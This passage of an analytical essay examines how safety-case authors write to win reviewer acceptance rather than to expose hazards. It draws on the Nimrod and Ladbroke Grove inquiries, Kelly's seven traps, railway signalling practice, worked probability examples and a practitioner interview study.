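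The worked example is a case of adversarial Goodhart, the variant that a reviewer can't simply discount, because authors adapt to whatever she rewards. The other three variants can make it worse. For example, an author looking for easy ways to impress her will soon discover that nobody can check a one-in-a-billion claim.

The damage from aiming at acceptance depends on how far acceptance can diverge from safety. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how often very large discrepancies between the measure and the goal occur. If these are common enough, pushing the measure further can make things worse. Polishing a safety case is merely useless if the engineer would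 otherwise have taken the week off, but it does harm if the more convincing document persuades the council to cancel its regular inspections.

### What acceptance tells an outsider

Most people who depend on a safety case never read it. Passengers, residents and ministers know only that a reviewer accepted it. What they can learn from this depends on whether acceptance would be more expected if the safety claim were true than if it were false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines an AI developer's safety argument, makes the same comparison for individual pieces of evidence. A test that safe and unsafe systems pass equally often provides no evidence of safety, however hard it was to carry out.

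The same reasoning applies to acceptance as a whole. In a second illustration, 20% of systems are unsafe, and an informative review passes 90% of the safe systems and 30% of the unsafe ones. Among 100 systems, 72 safe ones and 6 unsafe ones pass, so an outsider who hears that a system was accepted can lower her estimate of the chance that it is unsafe from 20% to 6/78, or 7.7%.

Then authors learn what the reviewer likes, and 95% of safe systems pass, along with 85% of unsafe ones. Of 100 systems, the reviewer accepts 76 safe and 17 unsafe ones, so the outsider's estimate of the chance that an accepted system is unsafe should fall only from 20% to 17/93, or 18.3%. The review is now almost worthless to her, but it may seem to her to be going well, because the share of cases that pass has risen from 78% to 93%, as it might if the industry were getting safer.

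The clifftop engineer's choice produces a similar gap. If every engineer polishes the case and the reviewer catches nothing, the reviewer accepts safe and unsafe paths at the same rate, so an accepted path still has a 20% chance of an unnoticed hazard. If every engineer searches for hazards instead, that chance falls to about 8.6%. Walkers can't tell whether their path's engineer polished or searched, because the certificate is the same either way.

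The greater danger is that the outsider does not know the review has changed. If she still believes the figure is 7.7% when it is really 18.3%, she will take risks she would otherwise have avoided. In 2017, the safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander introduced the term *probative blindness* for safety work that gives people more confidence than the knowledge it provides can justify. This can happen for innocent reasons, such as when a test could never have detected the fault. But aiming at acceptance is an especially effective way to produce it, because the author is trying to increase the reviewer's confidence and has no particular reason to increase the reviewer's knowledge.

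### Confirmation bias works without a reviewer

*Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. It can leave the same traces in a document as the pursuit of acceptance, such as tests that were bound to succeed and hazards that nobody investigated. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for improving safety arguments, calls confirmation bias a natural concern because the people who write a case are trying to support the system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats writing a safety case as an example of motivated reasoning, in which people reason towards a conclusion they have already chosen. It also lists overconfidence, groupthink and deference to authority as likely distortions.

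All of these biases can arise without a reviewer. An engineer who writes a safety case only for her own use may still test the posts that look sturdy, even though she gains nothing from fooling herself. The incentive to seek acceptance, by contrast, can affect someone who sees the situation clearly. The clifftop engineer may correctly believe that there is a 20% chance of a hazard and still polish the safety case.

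*Assurance 2.0* considers competent outside reviewers a good defence against confirmation bias, although they tend to be involved late and only occasionally. Yet authors have an incentive to aim at acceptance only because they need somebody's agreement. Telling authors about their biases might help those who sincerely want to find hazards, but it gives those who only want acceptance no reason to start looking.

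Changing the task may help with bias even if the rewards stay the same. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (2017) traces the bias to the goal of showing that the system is safe, and recommends building the argument on earlier analyses meant to show that hazards exist. This seems sensible, but an author who stands to lose by reporting hazards can do that analysis half-heartedly too.

The two problems also reinforce each other. Suppose the engineer in the worked example does search, but is so sure of the railing that he finds a hazard only 30% of the time. This raises the chance of a remaining hazard from 8% to 14%. It also raises his chance of timely acceptance from 74% to 77%, because he has less bad news to report. If a company promotes engineers whose cases pass on time, it will tend to promote the overconfident ones, even if nobody intends that.

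### Liability, repeated dealings and professional pride

The worked example has one author, one reviewer and one decision, and the author cares only about acceptance. Real authors usually have more to lose. Most obviously, the example leaves out what happens if the reviewer accepts the case and somebody falls.

Liability can make searching for hazards worthwhile when review can't, because a court can take away more than acceptance was worth. In the example, a reviewer can at most withhold acceptance, and even a perfect reviewer can't make searching worthwhile while reporting carries its penalty. If the reviewer catches nothing, searching becomes worthwhile once the engineer's employer expects to lose about 1.4 times the value of acceptance for each hazard that gets through review. That loss is an average over all such hazards, and most may never hurt anyone while the company is still around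 to pay. If one in ten leads to an accident that the company pays for, each accident has to cost it about 14 times the value of acceptance.

The kind of liability matters too. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes, however careful it was, bears the risk itself, so it no longer matters whether the law requires disclosure. A firm that pays only when it was careless takes enough care to avoid paying, and then has much the same reasons to investigate as it would without liability. If a court takes an accepted safety case as evidence of care, acceptance could push a company towards the second firm's position. Henry and Ottaviani say that American drug companies are largely shielded from liability unless someone shows that they misrepresented their evidence, though they add that their model could include losses from liability.

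Repeated dealings can have a similar effect. A contractor that expects to submit ten more cases to the same reviewer has reason to avoid being caught hiding or missing a serious hazard in this one, because she might stop trusting the contractor and go through the next ten line by line. However, authors who deal with the same reviewer for years also learn which questions she tends to ask, which makes their polishing more effective.

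Engineers also take pride in their work, and many would hate to leave a rusted bolt in place to meet an opening date. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows for this by assuming that workers enjoy working up to a point and need incentives only to go beyond it, so they still do the unmeasured task for a fixed wage. A salaried engineer whose pay and prospects don't depend on when the case passes may well spend the spare week searching if someone asks her to. But her manager often decides how she spends it, and the manager's prospects may depend on the date.

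## What do authors improve when they write for the reviewer?

It makes sense for an engineer with a spare week to polish a safety case to start with whatever the reviewer will notice. Under Ministry of Defence guidance, projects should identify the approvals they need and plan how to supply the information in time. This is sensible project management, but it also means that authors know early what each reviewer will look for.

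A reviewer can tell from her desk whether a report answers every requirement (*completeness*), looks like the reports she has accepted before (*format*), and makes only claims she can't refute (*defensibility*). All three qualities are desirable in a safety case and much easier to check than the bolts on a railing.

### Kelly's seven traps

In January 2008 Tim Kelly published a short article called *Are Safety Cases Working?* in the newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. He described seven traps, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises for the people who write military safety cases:

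- *The apologetic safety case.* The authors start after the design is final, and make the best argument they can from whatever evidence exists.
- *The document-centric view.* People think that the aim is to produce a document. Kelly thought this was perhaps the biggest trap.
- *The approximation to the truth.* The authors ignore the rough edges of the real system so that the argument looks coherent.
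- *Prescriptive safety cases.* Writing the case becomes routine, for example when authors work through a standard clause by clause.
- *Shelf-ware.* Nobody opens the safety case again after the reviewer accepts it.
- *Imbalance of skills.* An industry has people who can write safety cases but too few who can criticise them.
- *The illusion of pictures.* An impressive diagram makes both its authors and its readers overconfident.

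Haddon-Cave thought Kelly's article should be compulsory reading for many of the people selling safety cases, and listed a dozen shortcomings of his own in military safety cases. The two lists overlap a great deal, but Haddon-Cave had read Kelly and shared his concerns, which makes the overlap weaker evidence. Neither counted how many safety cases had each fault. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London is a more independent source. Its witnesses complained, several years before Kelly's article, of railway safety cases that operators had written mainly to comply with the regulations.

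The imbalance of skills helps to explain why easy checks matter so much. A reviewer who can't judge whether a fire analysis is right can still confirm that the report contains one. Haddon-Cave's list includes audits that examine how a safety case was produced and ignore its substance. At Ladbroke Grove, Major Holden, a former railway inspector, complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what happened on the ground. He suggested that some lacked the skill to do more, and that others believed their only job was to check that the operator complied with the accepted safety case. When auditors check only for compliance, an error in the safety case becomes part of the standard they work to. If the clifftop path's safety case requires a warden to walk the path every month, the auditor will confirm that he does, and nobody will ask whether he could see a rusted bolt.

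### Completeness

Regulators have good reason to ask for a complete safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, tells its inspectors to expect analysis of every activity and mode of operation, including start-up and shutdown. An inspector has to know the plant well to judge whether a case meets this expectation, and it is much easier to check the case against a standard clause by clause.

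Authors who know this can build the whole argument by following the standard clause by clause. Kelly warned that they may become so absorbed in complying with accepted structures that they lose sight of whether the argument is convincing for their particular system. Haddon-Cave described some cases as no more than a "secretarial exercise" and said that secretaries at consultancies had prepared some of them. The people who wrote the standard could include only the hazards they had thought of, so it may have no clause covering a danger peculiar to one aircraft, such as an overflow valve just in front of a hot pipe.

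Authors can also make a safety case look complete by giving every hazard the same amount of space. The reviewer then finds no gaps, but she can't tell which hazards could kill a whole crew and which could cause only a minor injury. Haddon-Cave called this failing to see the wood for the trees. He also complained that safety cases often cost too much for the risks or modifications they covered, as one would expect if authors treat small matters as thoroughly as large ones.

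Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces some of this loss of focus to authors who include material "just in case". He separates *risk arguments*, about how the engineers have controlled the causes of a hazard, from *confidence arguments*, about why the reader should trust the evidence. A load test on the railing belongs to the risk argument, and the tester's qualifications belong to the confidence argument. Hawkins would include a confidence argument only where there is a specific need. An author who worries about being asked for something has a reason to include confidence arguments everywhere, and the reader then has to search through them for the risk argument.

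The quickest way to make a safety case look complete is to claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refer the reader to the hazard log. Kelly gave this claim as an example of an approximation to the truth. It leaves out how the engineers dealt with each hazard, which is most of what a reader needs to know. Hawkins's simplified insulin pump example also starts from the hazard log, but it gives low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection separate branches of the argument, so a reader can question how the designers handled each one.

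That claim also covers only the hazards the team has identified. A team that searches less carefully will identify fewer hazards, and can truthfully make the claim sooner.

Reviewers find it hard to notice what an author has left out. *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books compares the Nimrod safety case with the food-safety plan of a butcher whose meat caused an outbreak of illness. The plan listed quality awards the butcher did not have and gave cooling times that were physically impossible. It also left out bought-in products, and mistakes in handling these caused the outbreak. The environmental health officers who inspected the business missed all of this. They could have discovered the false awards with a phone call, but to notice the missing products they had to compare the plan with what was on the counter.

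### Format

A familiar layout reassures a reviewer before she reads the argument, and it saves everyone time. Kelly and McDermid observed in *Safety Case Patterns* that engineers in well-defined fields often use the same approaches, although one might expect every safety case to be unique. A good template can pass on what earlier engineers learned, so that a new team doesn't have to work it out again.

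The subtitle of their paper is *Reusing Successful Arguments*, and an argument can succeed by being right or by being accepted. Authors quickly find out whether a reviewer accepted an argument, but may not find out for decades whether it was right. Kelly's later article warned organisations to worry when every safety case in a field starts to look the same. He wanted reviewers to ask whether the authors had forced the issues into the structure of a case that had already passed.

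Templates also make it easier for people who don't know the system to write about it. Haddon-Cave complained that project teams routinely paid outside consultants who might never have visited the type of aircraft, and that the people who flew and maintained it contributed little or nothing. At Ladbroke Grove, an assistant chief inspector of railways called the use of consultants to produce safety cases "completely ineffective". That is one official's view, and a consultant who spends a month with the mechanics may do good work. But a consultant with a template can fill in most of it from old drawings and certificates. This is probably one reason why, as Haddon-Cave also complained, the safety cases of old aircraft described them as they were designed and ignored wear and deterioration.

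Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws an argument as a tree, raises a similar problem. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN diagrams that were yards long. Kelly, who had helped develop the notation and so had little reason to exaggerate its dangers, warned that people are easily "dazzled" by complex, coloured diagrams. The number of boxes doesn't show how good the reasoning is. Habli and Kelly (2007) explained in *Safety Case Depictions vs. Safety Cases* that the safety case is the reasoning itself, and that a diagram only represents it and may not do so accurately. They thought the notation could create an illusion of a strong case.

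This happens partly because of the arrows in GSN diagrams. An arrow from "the railing can hold a crowd" to "load test certificate" looks the same whether the engineers tested every post or only one. It shows that the author offers the certificate as support, but a reader can easily take it to mean that the certificate is enough.

Haddon-Cave also worried that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the author puts the conclusion that the system is safe at the top and then looks for things to put underneath. SCSC's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), which covers safety cases and similar arguments about properties such as security, raises the same concern about claims written before there is any evidence. Such claims help with planning because they show what the team still needs to find out, but the team also has to look for evidence against them, and somebody has to review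 them critically.

### Defensibility

SCSC also advises that arguments should withstand reasonable criticism. An argument can withstand criticism because it is correct, or because it contains nothing a critic can test. A reviewer in a meeting can't always tell which. If she raises an objection and the author has an answer, she will probably move on, since checking the answer might require another month of tests.

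Authors can make a claim easier to defend by narrowing it. In Hawkins's example, the top claim is that the insulin pump is adequately safe for "routine use", which he defines as use that follows the user's guide. The claim needs some limit like this, because nobody could argue that a pump is safe however people use it. But if a third of patients skipped a step in the guide because it was fiddly, the claim would still be true and those patients would still be in danger. Narrowing a claim is honest when the stated conditions are close to how people really use the system, which a reviewer can check only by asking or watching users.

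An author can also leave a claim vague. No observation could refute a statement that inspections are "appropriate" or that a risk is "being managed". Haddon-Cave found the language of safety cases hard to understand. Some of this is surely just bad writing, but an author who fears difficult questions has little reason to improve it.

If everyone already knows about a weakness, the author has to explain it away. Kelly summed up the apologetic safety case as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...". He blamed timing for much of this. When engineers write a thorough safety case after the design is final, they may discover problems and have three options: redesign the system, restrict how people use it, or find a reason why the problem is acceptable. Redesign may be unaffordable, and restrictions make the system less useful. The reason may still be good, since many defects are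 harmless, but it deserves more suspicion if nobody thought of it until redesign had been ruled out. The customer may not be very suspicious because they have already paid for the design, and Haddon-Cave noted that cases written only for compliance tend to give the customer or designer the answer they want.

Excessive caution can also make a safety case easier to defend, because reviewers seldom criticise an author for being too careful. Nuclear engineers often use *conservative* figures, such as a radiation dose higher than their best estimate, to be on the safe side. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) describes overdoing this as relatively common, and warns that it makes safety cases larger, more complex and more expensive. If a safety case exaggerates one hazard's risk tenfold and another's twofold, the operator also can't tell which is worse. Another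 ONR guide tells inspectors to expect appropriate conservatism without an accumulation of excessive pessimism.

Caveats are harder to judge. Every safety case depends on people operating the system in a certain way, so the author has to state the conditions. A condition such as "provided that staff inspect the bolts every year" is useful if the staff know about it and have the time and tools to do it. Otherwise, it mainly shifts the blame. The crews and engineers at RAF Kinloss did not know the safety case existed, so they could not have followed its conditions. This makes shelf-ware more serious than wasted paper, because its caveats protect only the author. ONR expects a visible route from each requirement in the safety case, through the operating instructions, to what people do on the site. A reviewer could pick one caveat and follow it along this route to the person who is supposed to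 act on it.

### One hazard entry, written twice

The following invented entry from the hazard log for the clifftop path concerns a railing with 140 posts, each held down by bolts under a metal cap. Everything in both versions is true, except that "improbable" is a guess.

| Line | Written to pass | Written to inform |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Fall from height. | A post comes loose when people lean on the railing, and someone falls 30 metres onto rocks. |
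| Cause | Structural failure of barrier. | Salt air rusts the bolts. The caps hide the rust. |
| Safeguards | Railing built to the relevant standard; warning signs; monthly inspection. | Only the railing can stop a fall. The warden walks the path monthly but does not lift the caps. |
| Evidence | Load test certificate. All tested posts passed. | Six posts near the car park held on the day of installation, three years ago. We have tested none on the headland, where the wind is strongest. |
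| Likelihood | Improbable. | Unknown on the headland. In March we lifted five caps there and found heavy rust under two. |
| Status | Closed, subject to maintenance in line with the manufacturer's recommendations. | Open. The headland stays shut until we have tested 12 posts there. If any fails, we will replace every bolt on the headland. Path engineer to finish by 1 May. |

"Fall from height" would apply equally to a ladder, and "structural failure of barrier" adds little. The informative version names rust and says where to look for it, so anyone with a spanner can check.

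On the safeguards line, the version written to pass appears to offer three layers of protection but has only one, because a sign can't support a person's weight and the monthly inspection would miss the rust. A reviewer who counts the safeguards without asking what each one does will prefer this version.

The evidence line may matter most. Both versions refer to the same test, but the short one leaves out how many posts the engineers tested, where the posts were and when the test took place. A reader who has these three facts can see that the test is evidence of almost nothing about the headland today.

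If a reviewer insists on a rating in every box, authors will write "improbable", which looks like a finding, instead of "unknown", which is more accurate but looks like unfinished work.

The closed entry leaves the problem to whoever maintains the path, who isn't told that the bolts need checking. If a post fails next year, the council can blame poor maintenance. The open entry gives one person a job and a date, along with a result that would change the plan.

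The version written to pass is better by the standards a hurried reviewer can apply, because it has a conventional answer on every line and is hard to criticize. The other version would probably prompt her to ask why nobody tested the headland and whether 12 posts are enough. Those questions might prevent a death, but they might also make the council miss its opening date.

### When completeness and format help an honest reviewer

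Reviewers should still pay attention to completeness and format. The Nimrod hazard log had an entry for each hazard, so Haddon-Cave could count the ones that BAE Systems had left open. The unfinished work would have been much harder to find if the company had described the hazards in a long essay.

ONR advises operators of large projects to plan the structure of a safety case before they start writing, partly because the plan can reveal "holes" early. A blank box shows the team that work remains. This works as long as authors can leave the box blank without penalty. Once reviewers start sending back any report with a gap, authors fill the gaps, some with a sentence that took a minute to write. The reviewer can then no longer see where the authors' knowledge ran out, which is the most useful thing she could have learned from the form.

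Checking for completeness helps most in drafts and working logs, where approval doesn't depend on it yet. In a finished report, it can still catch a careless author, but not one who has learned to fill gaps with phrases like "subject to further monitoring".

Standard formats also help reviewers. SCSC points out that safety cases have no universally agreed structure, although some industries set one to make cases consistent for the people who use them. A reviewer who knows where to find the evidence for each claim can spend her time judging it. She can also compare two cases and ask why one has a branch about corrosion and the other has none.

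The format stops helping the reviewer once she could have predicted the content without seeing the system. She can test a paragraph of the safety case by replacing the system's name with another's. If the paragraph would be just as acceptable for the other system, it contains nothing the author learned from this one. Some paragraphs will fail the test harmlessly, such as a description of the law that applies to all such systems, but the argument about the main hazard should not.

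GSN diagrams can pass this test when authors draw them candidly. The notation includes a symbol for a claim that still needs support, so authors can show where an argument is unfinished, and a reviewer can go straight to the weak spots. If authors expect her to reject any diagram containing that symbol, they can remove it by attaching any convenient document to the claim.

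## Why does length become a defence?

Attaching a convenient document to a weak claim also makes the safety case longer. Authors have many reasons to add pages like this and few to remove them. Each addition may be sensible for the person who makes it, but together they can produce a document that nobody, including its authors, reads in full.

### Why authors add pages and rarely cut them

A reviewer may send back a safety case that leaves something out, and after an accident an investigator may ask why the cause was missing from it. An unnecessary page rarely gets anyone into trouble. In *Understanding the 'English Disease...'* (2009), the railway consultant Wim Coenraad complained that Britain was exporting a style of safety assurance dominated by fear of litigation and indemnity claims. He called this style "risk-averse" and thought it should be based on risk instead.

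The engineer writing the clifftop safety case is deciding whether to add a page about lightning, which would take him half an hour (the numbers here are invented). He thinks there is one chance in 500 that the reviewer would send the case back without it, and the delay would cost the council £50,000. Adding the page therefore saves the council £100 on average, which is more than half an hour of his time costs, so he adds it. The reviewer needs three minutes to read the page, but none of that time is his. If he adds 200 pages this way, each decision is reasonable, but the reviewer has ten more hours of reading.

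The law holds an offshore operator to what its accepted case describes, so extra text can occasionally cause problems for the author. But the author can still safely add background, summaries of standards and descriptions of equipment, which seldom help the reviewer understand the risk.

Reviewers make safety cases longer too. When a reviewer asks a question, the author usually answers by adding a paragraph, and the reviewer has little reason to ask for a cut elsewhere. Weits and Stanghellini (2019) observed in *Misuse of safety cases*, from their experience of railway signalling projects, that suppliers are tempted to provide only the minimum when customers or assessors start asking for more evidence late in a project. The document then grows by just enough to end the discussion wherever somebody asked a question.

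Companies also tend to keep text that reviewers have accepted. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid found in *Safety Case Development* that companies often repeat information across the safety cases for similar systems. Copying an accepted paragraph into the next case feels safer than leaving it out. After a few projects, nobody may remember which question it answered, and whoever deletes it will have to explain why if the question comes up again.

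Safety case authors often don't know how much is enough. Inge, Gardner and Brooking explain in *Rationalising safety cases for naval systems* that the Ministry of Defence is flexible about a safety case's format, structure and rigour. This lets authors fit the case to the project, but leaves them unsure what the ministry will accept. People used to believe that every item the ministry bought needed its own exhaustive case, and Inge and colleagues still frequently find lengthy reports on minor equipment that poses very little hazard. The maritime regulator's list of 13 recommended topics, from crewing levels to emergency preparedness, can make this worse by tempting authors to write a similar amount on each topic and to fill in the ones that aren't relevant.

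Guidance can become too long as well. ONR, the nuclear regulator, has replaced two of its guides for inspectors with one to remove "unnecessary complexity, duplication and detail" (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026). A safety case author facing two overlapping guides has good reason to address both.

### The "thud factor"

Haddon-Cave gave "invoice justification" and "thud factor" as two less respectable reasons for the length of military safety cases. "Thud factor" presumably refers to the noise a long report makes when it lands on a desk. Project teams paid consultants large sums for this paperwork, which some of the consultants called "bumpf", a British word for tedious documents.

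A search that finds no hazards leaves little to show on paper, while a 500-page report shows that somebody did some work. A long report used to be reasonable evidence that somebody had spent time on it, though not that they had spent it on the right things. That evidence gets weaker as copying old reports and using AI make text easier to produce.

*Is Too Much Safety Safe* (2023), a consultancy's paper, describes customers who treat a system as safe because it comes with "a mountain of expensive, time-consuming, and inconclusive paperwork". It attributes this to a growing focus on preparing documents to get through a "gate", a point in a project where somebody has to give approval. The Military Aviation Authority calls the same habit "arguing by weight of paper".

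### What a reviewer can read in 40 hours

Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours for a safety case and reads at three minutes a page, which is fast for technical material. She can read 800 pages. If the case is longer, assume she picks pages at random. The table shows how much she misses.

| Length of the case | Time to read all of it | Chance that she reads a given page | Chance that she reads both of two given pages |
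|---|---|---|---|
| 600 pages | 30 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 1,200 pages | 60 hours | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 2,000 pages | 100 hours | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 4,000 pages | 200 hours | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The last column matters because a reviewer can spot some mistakes only by reading two pages. She might read on page 212 that the warden checks the bolts every month, and on page 1,640 that the caps over the bolts stay sealed for five years. Each page looks fine alone. In a 2,000-page case she has about a 16% chance of reading both, and she still has to remember the first when she reaches the second.

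Hiring more reviewers only partly helps. Three people could divide up all 2,000 pages and read them in about 33 hours each, but if the two contradictory pages could be anywhere, there is only a one-in-three chance that the same person reads both.

A good reviewer starts with the hazards that could kill people and follows the references from there instead of reading at random, so she will do better on those hazards than the table suggests. She may do worse on a contradiction in a section she has no reason to open. The 600-page case also leaves her ten spare hours, enough to visit the path and lift a few caps.

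Wilson and colleagues described similar problems from their experience of the aerospace, automotive, nuclear and rail industries. They warned that the volume of low-level analysis can obscure the main argument. They had also seen "surprising inconsistencies" between different analyses in the same case. Whenever they studied an industrial safety case, they had to annotate and cross-reference it to follow its argument. The long documents also left out things a reader needed, such as the formulas behind a calculation or what the most experienced engineers knew about the system.

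However, after doing this work they often found the argument convincing. They thought skilled engineers normally produced sound cases, and that these problems were more likely to cause errors later, when somebody changed the system. This is informed opinion, but it is weak evidence of how many errors reviewers miss. To measure that, someone could plant the same contradictions in a short and a long version of one safety case, give the versions to different reviewers, and count how many each group finds.

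Length can also discourage people from fixing known problems. Weits and Stanghellini explain that any change to a signalling system after approval can invalidate its safety case, unless the supplier can show that the change is insignificant. If the case is invalidated, the supplier has to recheck a document full of references and have it assessed again. In one of their examples, a minor error in a distance calculation meant that signallers could cancel a route by hand only when they knew that no train was approaching, or that any approaching train had stopped. The restriction stayed for a long time because the project team chose not to update the approved version. Weits and Stanghellini admit that they simplified and exaggerated their examples, but the incentive they describe is plausible.

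### Hidden on purpose or buried by accident

An author can use length to hide a weakness. Suppose the clifftop engineer mentions the rusted bolts only on page 1,412, in an appendix about paint. He hasn't lied, and if a post fails he can prove that the council had the information. This protects him better than leaving the rust out would, but only if the reviewer doesn't find the page.

The same page could also end up there by accident. A painter lifts some caps, notices rust and mentions it in his report on the paintwork. Somebody files the report in an appendix, and nobody connects it with the load test. Wilson and colleagues observed that engineers often handle the relationships between analyses ad hoc, so things like this probably happen without any plan.

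A reader can't tell these two documents apart without knowing what the engineer knew and what he said when they met. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately concealed the Nimrod's open hazards at the handover. That doesn't imply that the company made its reports long to hide anything, but he recalled in his later speech that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon. Because the customer hadn't read the reports properly, the company could largely decide what the customer knew by choosing what to present.

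Accidental burial may be more dangerous than deliberate burial. An engineer who hides the rust at least knows about it, and might quietly replace the bolts. If the mention of rust ended up in the appendix by accident, perhaps nobody responsible for the railing knows about it.

### Which details does a complex system need?

Some systems are complicated and do need long safety cases. Wilson and colleagues attributed much of the growth in safety cases to more complex systems and to standards that demanded more detailed analysis, neither of which is the fault of a safety case's author. Inge and colleagues point out that a warship isn't safe merely because each of its components is. Somebody also has to argue that the components work together and don't interfere with each other in dangerous ways. A short report that skipped this argument would be worse than a long one that included it.

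Most of this detail can stay in the supporting material. In his Ladbroke Grove inquiry, Lord Cullen thought it should be enough for a railway safety case to point to the methods used and to where readers could find the details. But moving pages elsewhere saves the reviewer time only if she can safely leave some of them unread, and she can't if a ten-page safety case has 300 references that are all essential.

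One way to tell needed detail from defensive detail is to ask what anyone would do differently if the page said something else. Here is how that might work for the clifftop path, again with invented material:

| Material | Pages | What would change if it said something different? |
|---|---|---|
| Load test results for each of the 140 posts | 4 | The council would replace any post that failed. |
| Calculation of how fast the bolts rust, with its assumptions | 3 | The warden would inspect the bolts more or less often. |
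| CVs of everyone at the testing company | 12 | Nothing, unless somebody doubts the test. |
| History of the law on coastal paths | 6 | Nothing. |
| Answers to a reviewer's questions about another path | 9 | Nothing, unless the two paths share a hazard. |

The test results belong in the case, even though they are dull and repetitive and a reviewer may look at only a few of them. The history might be much better written and still be useless to her.

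Inge and colleagues suggest matching the level of detail to the risk. For simple equipment with no known effect on safety, one general argument could cover a whole list of items, once a qualified person has confirmed that it suits them. For simple equipment that affects safety but that existing standards control well, authors could reuse an argument and attach specific evidence for each item. They would have to name the manual that controls a hazard and check that it contains the right instructions, instead of just writing "documentation". For items essential to a ship's safety, a newer defence standard requires engineers to identify what each item must do and how well it must perform.

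This way of saving pages relies on somebody sorting the items correctly. An engineer looking at the Nimrod's hot-air duct by itself might have considered it well understood, but it was dangerous largely because of the fuel around it.

### Coenraad's ten pages

Coenraad argued that it should be possible to write a "one-page safety case", though he allowed that it might take ten pages. He thought an independent assessor should be able to review it in two weeks. He reasoned that railway suppliers already follow recognised engineering and safety processes and record what they do. If they do this well, the safety case only has to explain it. He also wanted the supplier and the assessor to agree at the start on what the supplier would deliver and how the assessor would judge it, which would give authors less reason to add pages just in case.

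Weits and Stanghellini took up the idea ten years later, though Weits worked for the same company as Coenraad, so this isn't independent support. They wanted suppliers to keep their safety records up to date so that anyone could extract a safety case from them at any time. In their experience, suppliers often put off checks until the safety case needs them, then rush to finish in the last weeks before a deadline. Doubts about unfinished tasks lead to requests for frequent updates, each with a full reassessment. If they are right, safety cases are bulky and repeatedly revised partly because safety work is done late, and a page limit alone would not fix that.

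Coenraad's argument depends heavily on the underlying work being sound. BAE Systems could have filled ten pages describing the recognised process it was following for the Nimrod, the hazard log it kept and the independent adviser who would check it, and those pages might have been very reassuring. Inge and colleagues warn that an argument based on a company's safety procedures needs evidence that people actually applied them to the product. A reviewer with a ten-page case therefore has to check the work behind it, for example by tracing a few hazards to the test results and the equipment itself. At three minutes a page, she would finish reading in half an hour and have almost all of the two weeks left for these checks.

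## How strong is the evidence beyond Nimrod?

On the projects Weits and Stanghellini knew, the safety case had started to determine the safety work. They wanted suppliers to be able to extract a safety case from their records at any time. Their account usefully adds to the evidence from Nimrod because it describes everyday work on railway signalling rather than the run-up to an accident.

### Railway signalling

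In the healthy arrangement, which Weits and Stanghellini call "push", engineers look for hazards, check designs and record changes throughout a project, and the safety case summarises what they did. In the "pull" arrangement, which Weits and Stanghellini often saw in practice, the need to finish the safety case determines what safety work people do, how much and when.

They give two main causes. People are optimistic at the start of a project and work from assumptions and draft documents, expecting to check the details later. The customer also can't see much of how the supplier manages safety from day to day, so it is easiest to wait for the safety case to demonstrate it. The case and its independent assessment then become "a kind of final exam". The supplier doesn't know how thoroughly to prepare and may be tempted to prepare lightly. Fixing a serious problem found that late causes delays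 and extra cost.

Work that the review doesn't cover tends not to get done. One of their examples is software tools for preparing signalling data, which date from long before the 2011 standard for railway software came into force. Because the tools are old, the supplier can put off validating them to the new standard. When the tools need an upgrade for a slightly different use, somebody has to produce the evidence quickly and may produce only enough for that use. The next project then has to repeat the work.

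A second problem is that changing an approved system means reopening the safety case. This is why the project team with the faulty distance calculation kept its restriction on signallers for so long. Teams also save up known bugs in a log, where people find and record the same bug several times. This makes it harder for outsiders to judge the system's state, which gives the customer even more reason to rely on the safety case. Weits and Stanghellini worry that this slow cycle also delays security patches, which operators may need quickly.

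All of this is believable, but it isn't strong evidence. They say the paper, which uses simplified examples, is to some extent "a work of fiction". They don't say how many projects worked this way or report any resulting accidents. Stanghellini worked for Alstom, a signalling supplier, so he was partly criticising his own side, but a supplier would also benefit from fewer reassessments.

It is also unclear what would happen without the review. A late and overoptimistic team might neglect safety work even more if it never had to submit a safety case. Weits and Stanghellini complain that customers and suppliers use the safety case as leverage to get overdue tasks finished, such as completing the hazard log, but this may be better than nothing for a customer who has no other way to get them done.

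They disagree with other critics about who writes safety cases. They cite Mike Bates, who complained at a 2018 symposium that companies outsource safety cases to consultants unfamiliar with the facility. In their experience, though, the people who write safety cases for railway signalling are closely involved in the projects. If that is right, knowing the system well doesn't protect writers from coming to treat passing review as the goal.

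### Interviews with practitioners

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked on software for cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft, for 45 to 60 minutes each. They were two developers, two safety analysts, a research engineer, two assessors from an American certifying agency and two academics. In a survey afterwards, the interviewees rated the benefits and problems that had come up, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important").

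Clearer communication between developers and assessors tied for first place with more rigorous thinking about safety, each with an average of 3.86. Seven people had mentioned the first benefit, and three, including both developers, had mentioned the second. One analyst said that writing down the argument made people notice their assumptions and ask whether they had evidence for them. Lord Cullen hoped for this benefit after Piper Alpha.

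The participants rated all seven types of problem above 3 on average. They rated finding their way around large safety cases as the most important problem. The danger that manufacturers might overlook or omit something, through confirmation bias or a conflict of interest, came sixth.

This suggests that practitioners don't see the pursuit of acceptance as their main difficulty, but the ranking is weak evidence.

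Cheng and colleagues invited 45 people, mostly personal contacts and attendees of software safety events, and only nine agreed to take part. The published averages for the benefits are possible with seven answers but not nine, so two people apparently skipped those questions. Authors may also be poor judges of how much their conflicts of interest affect them.

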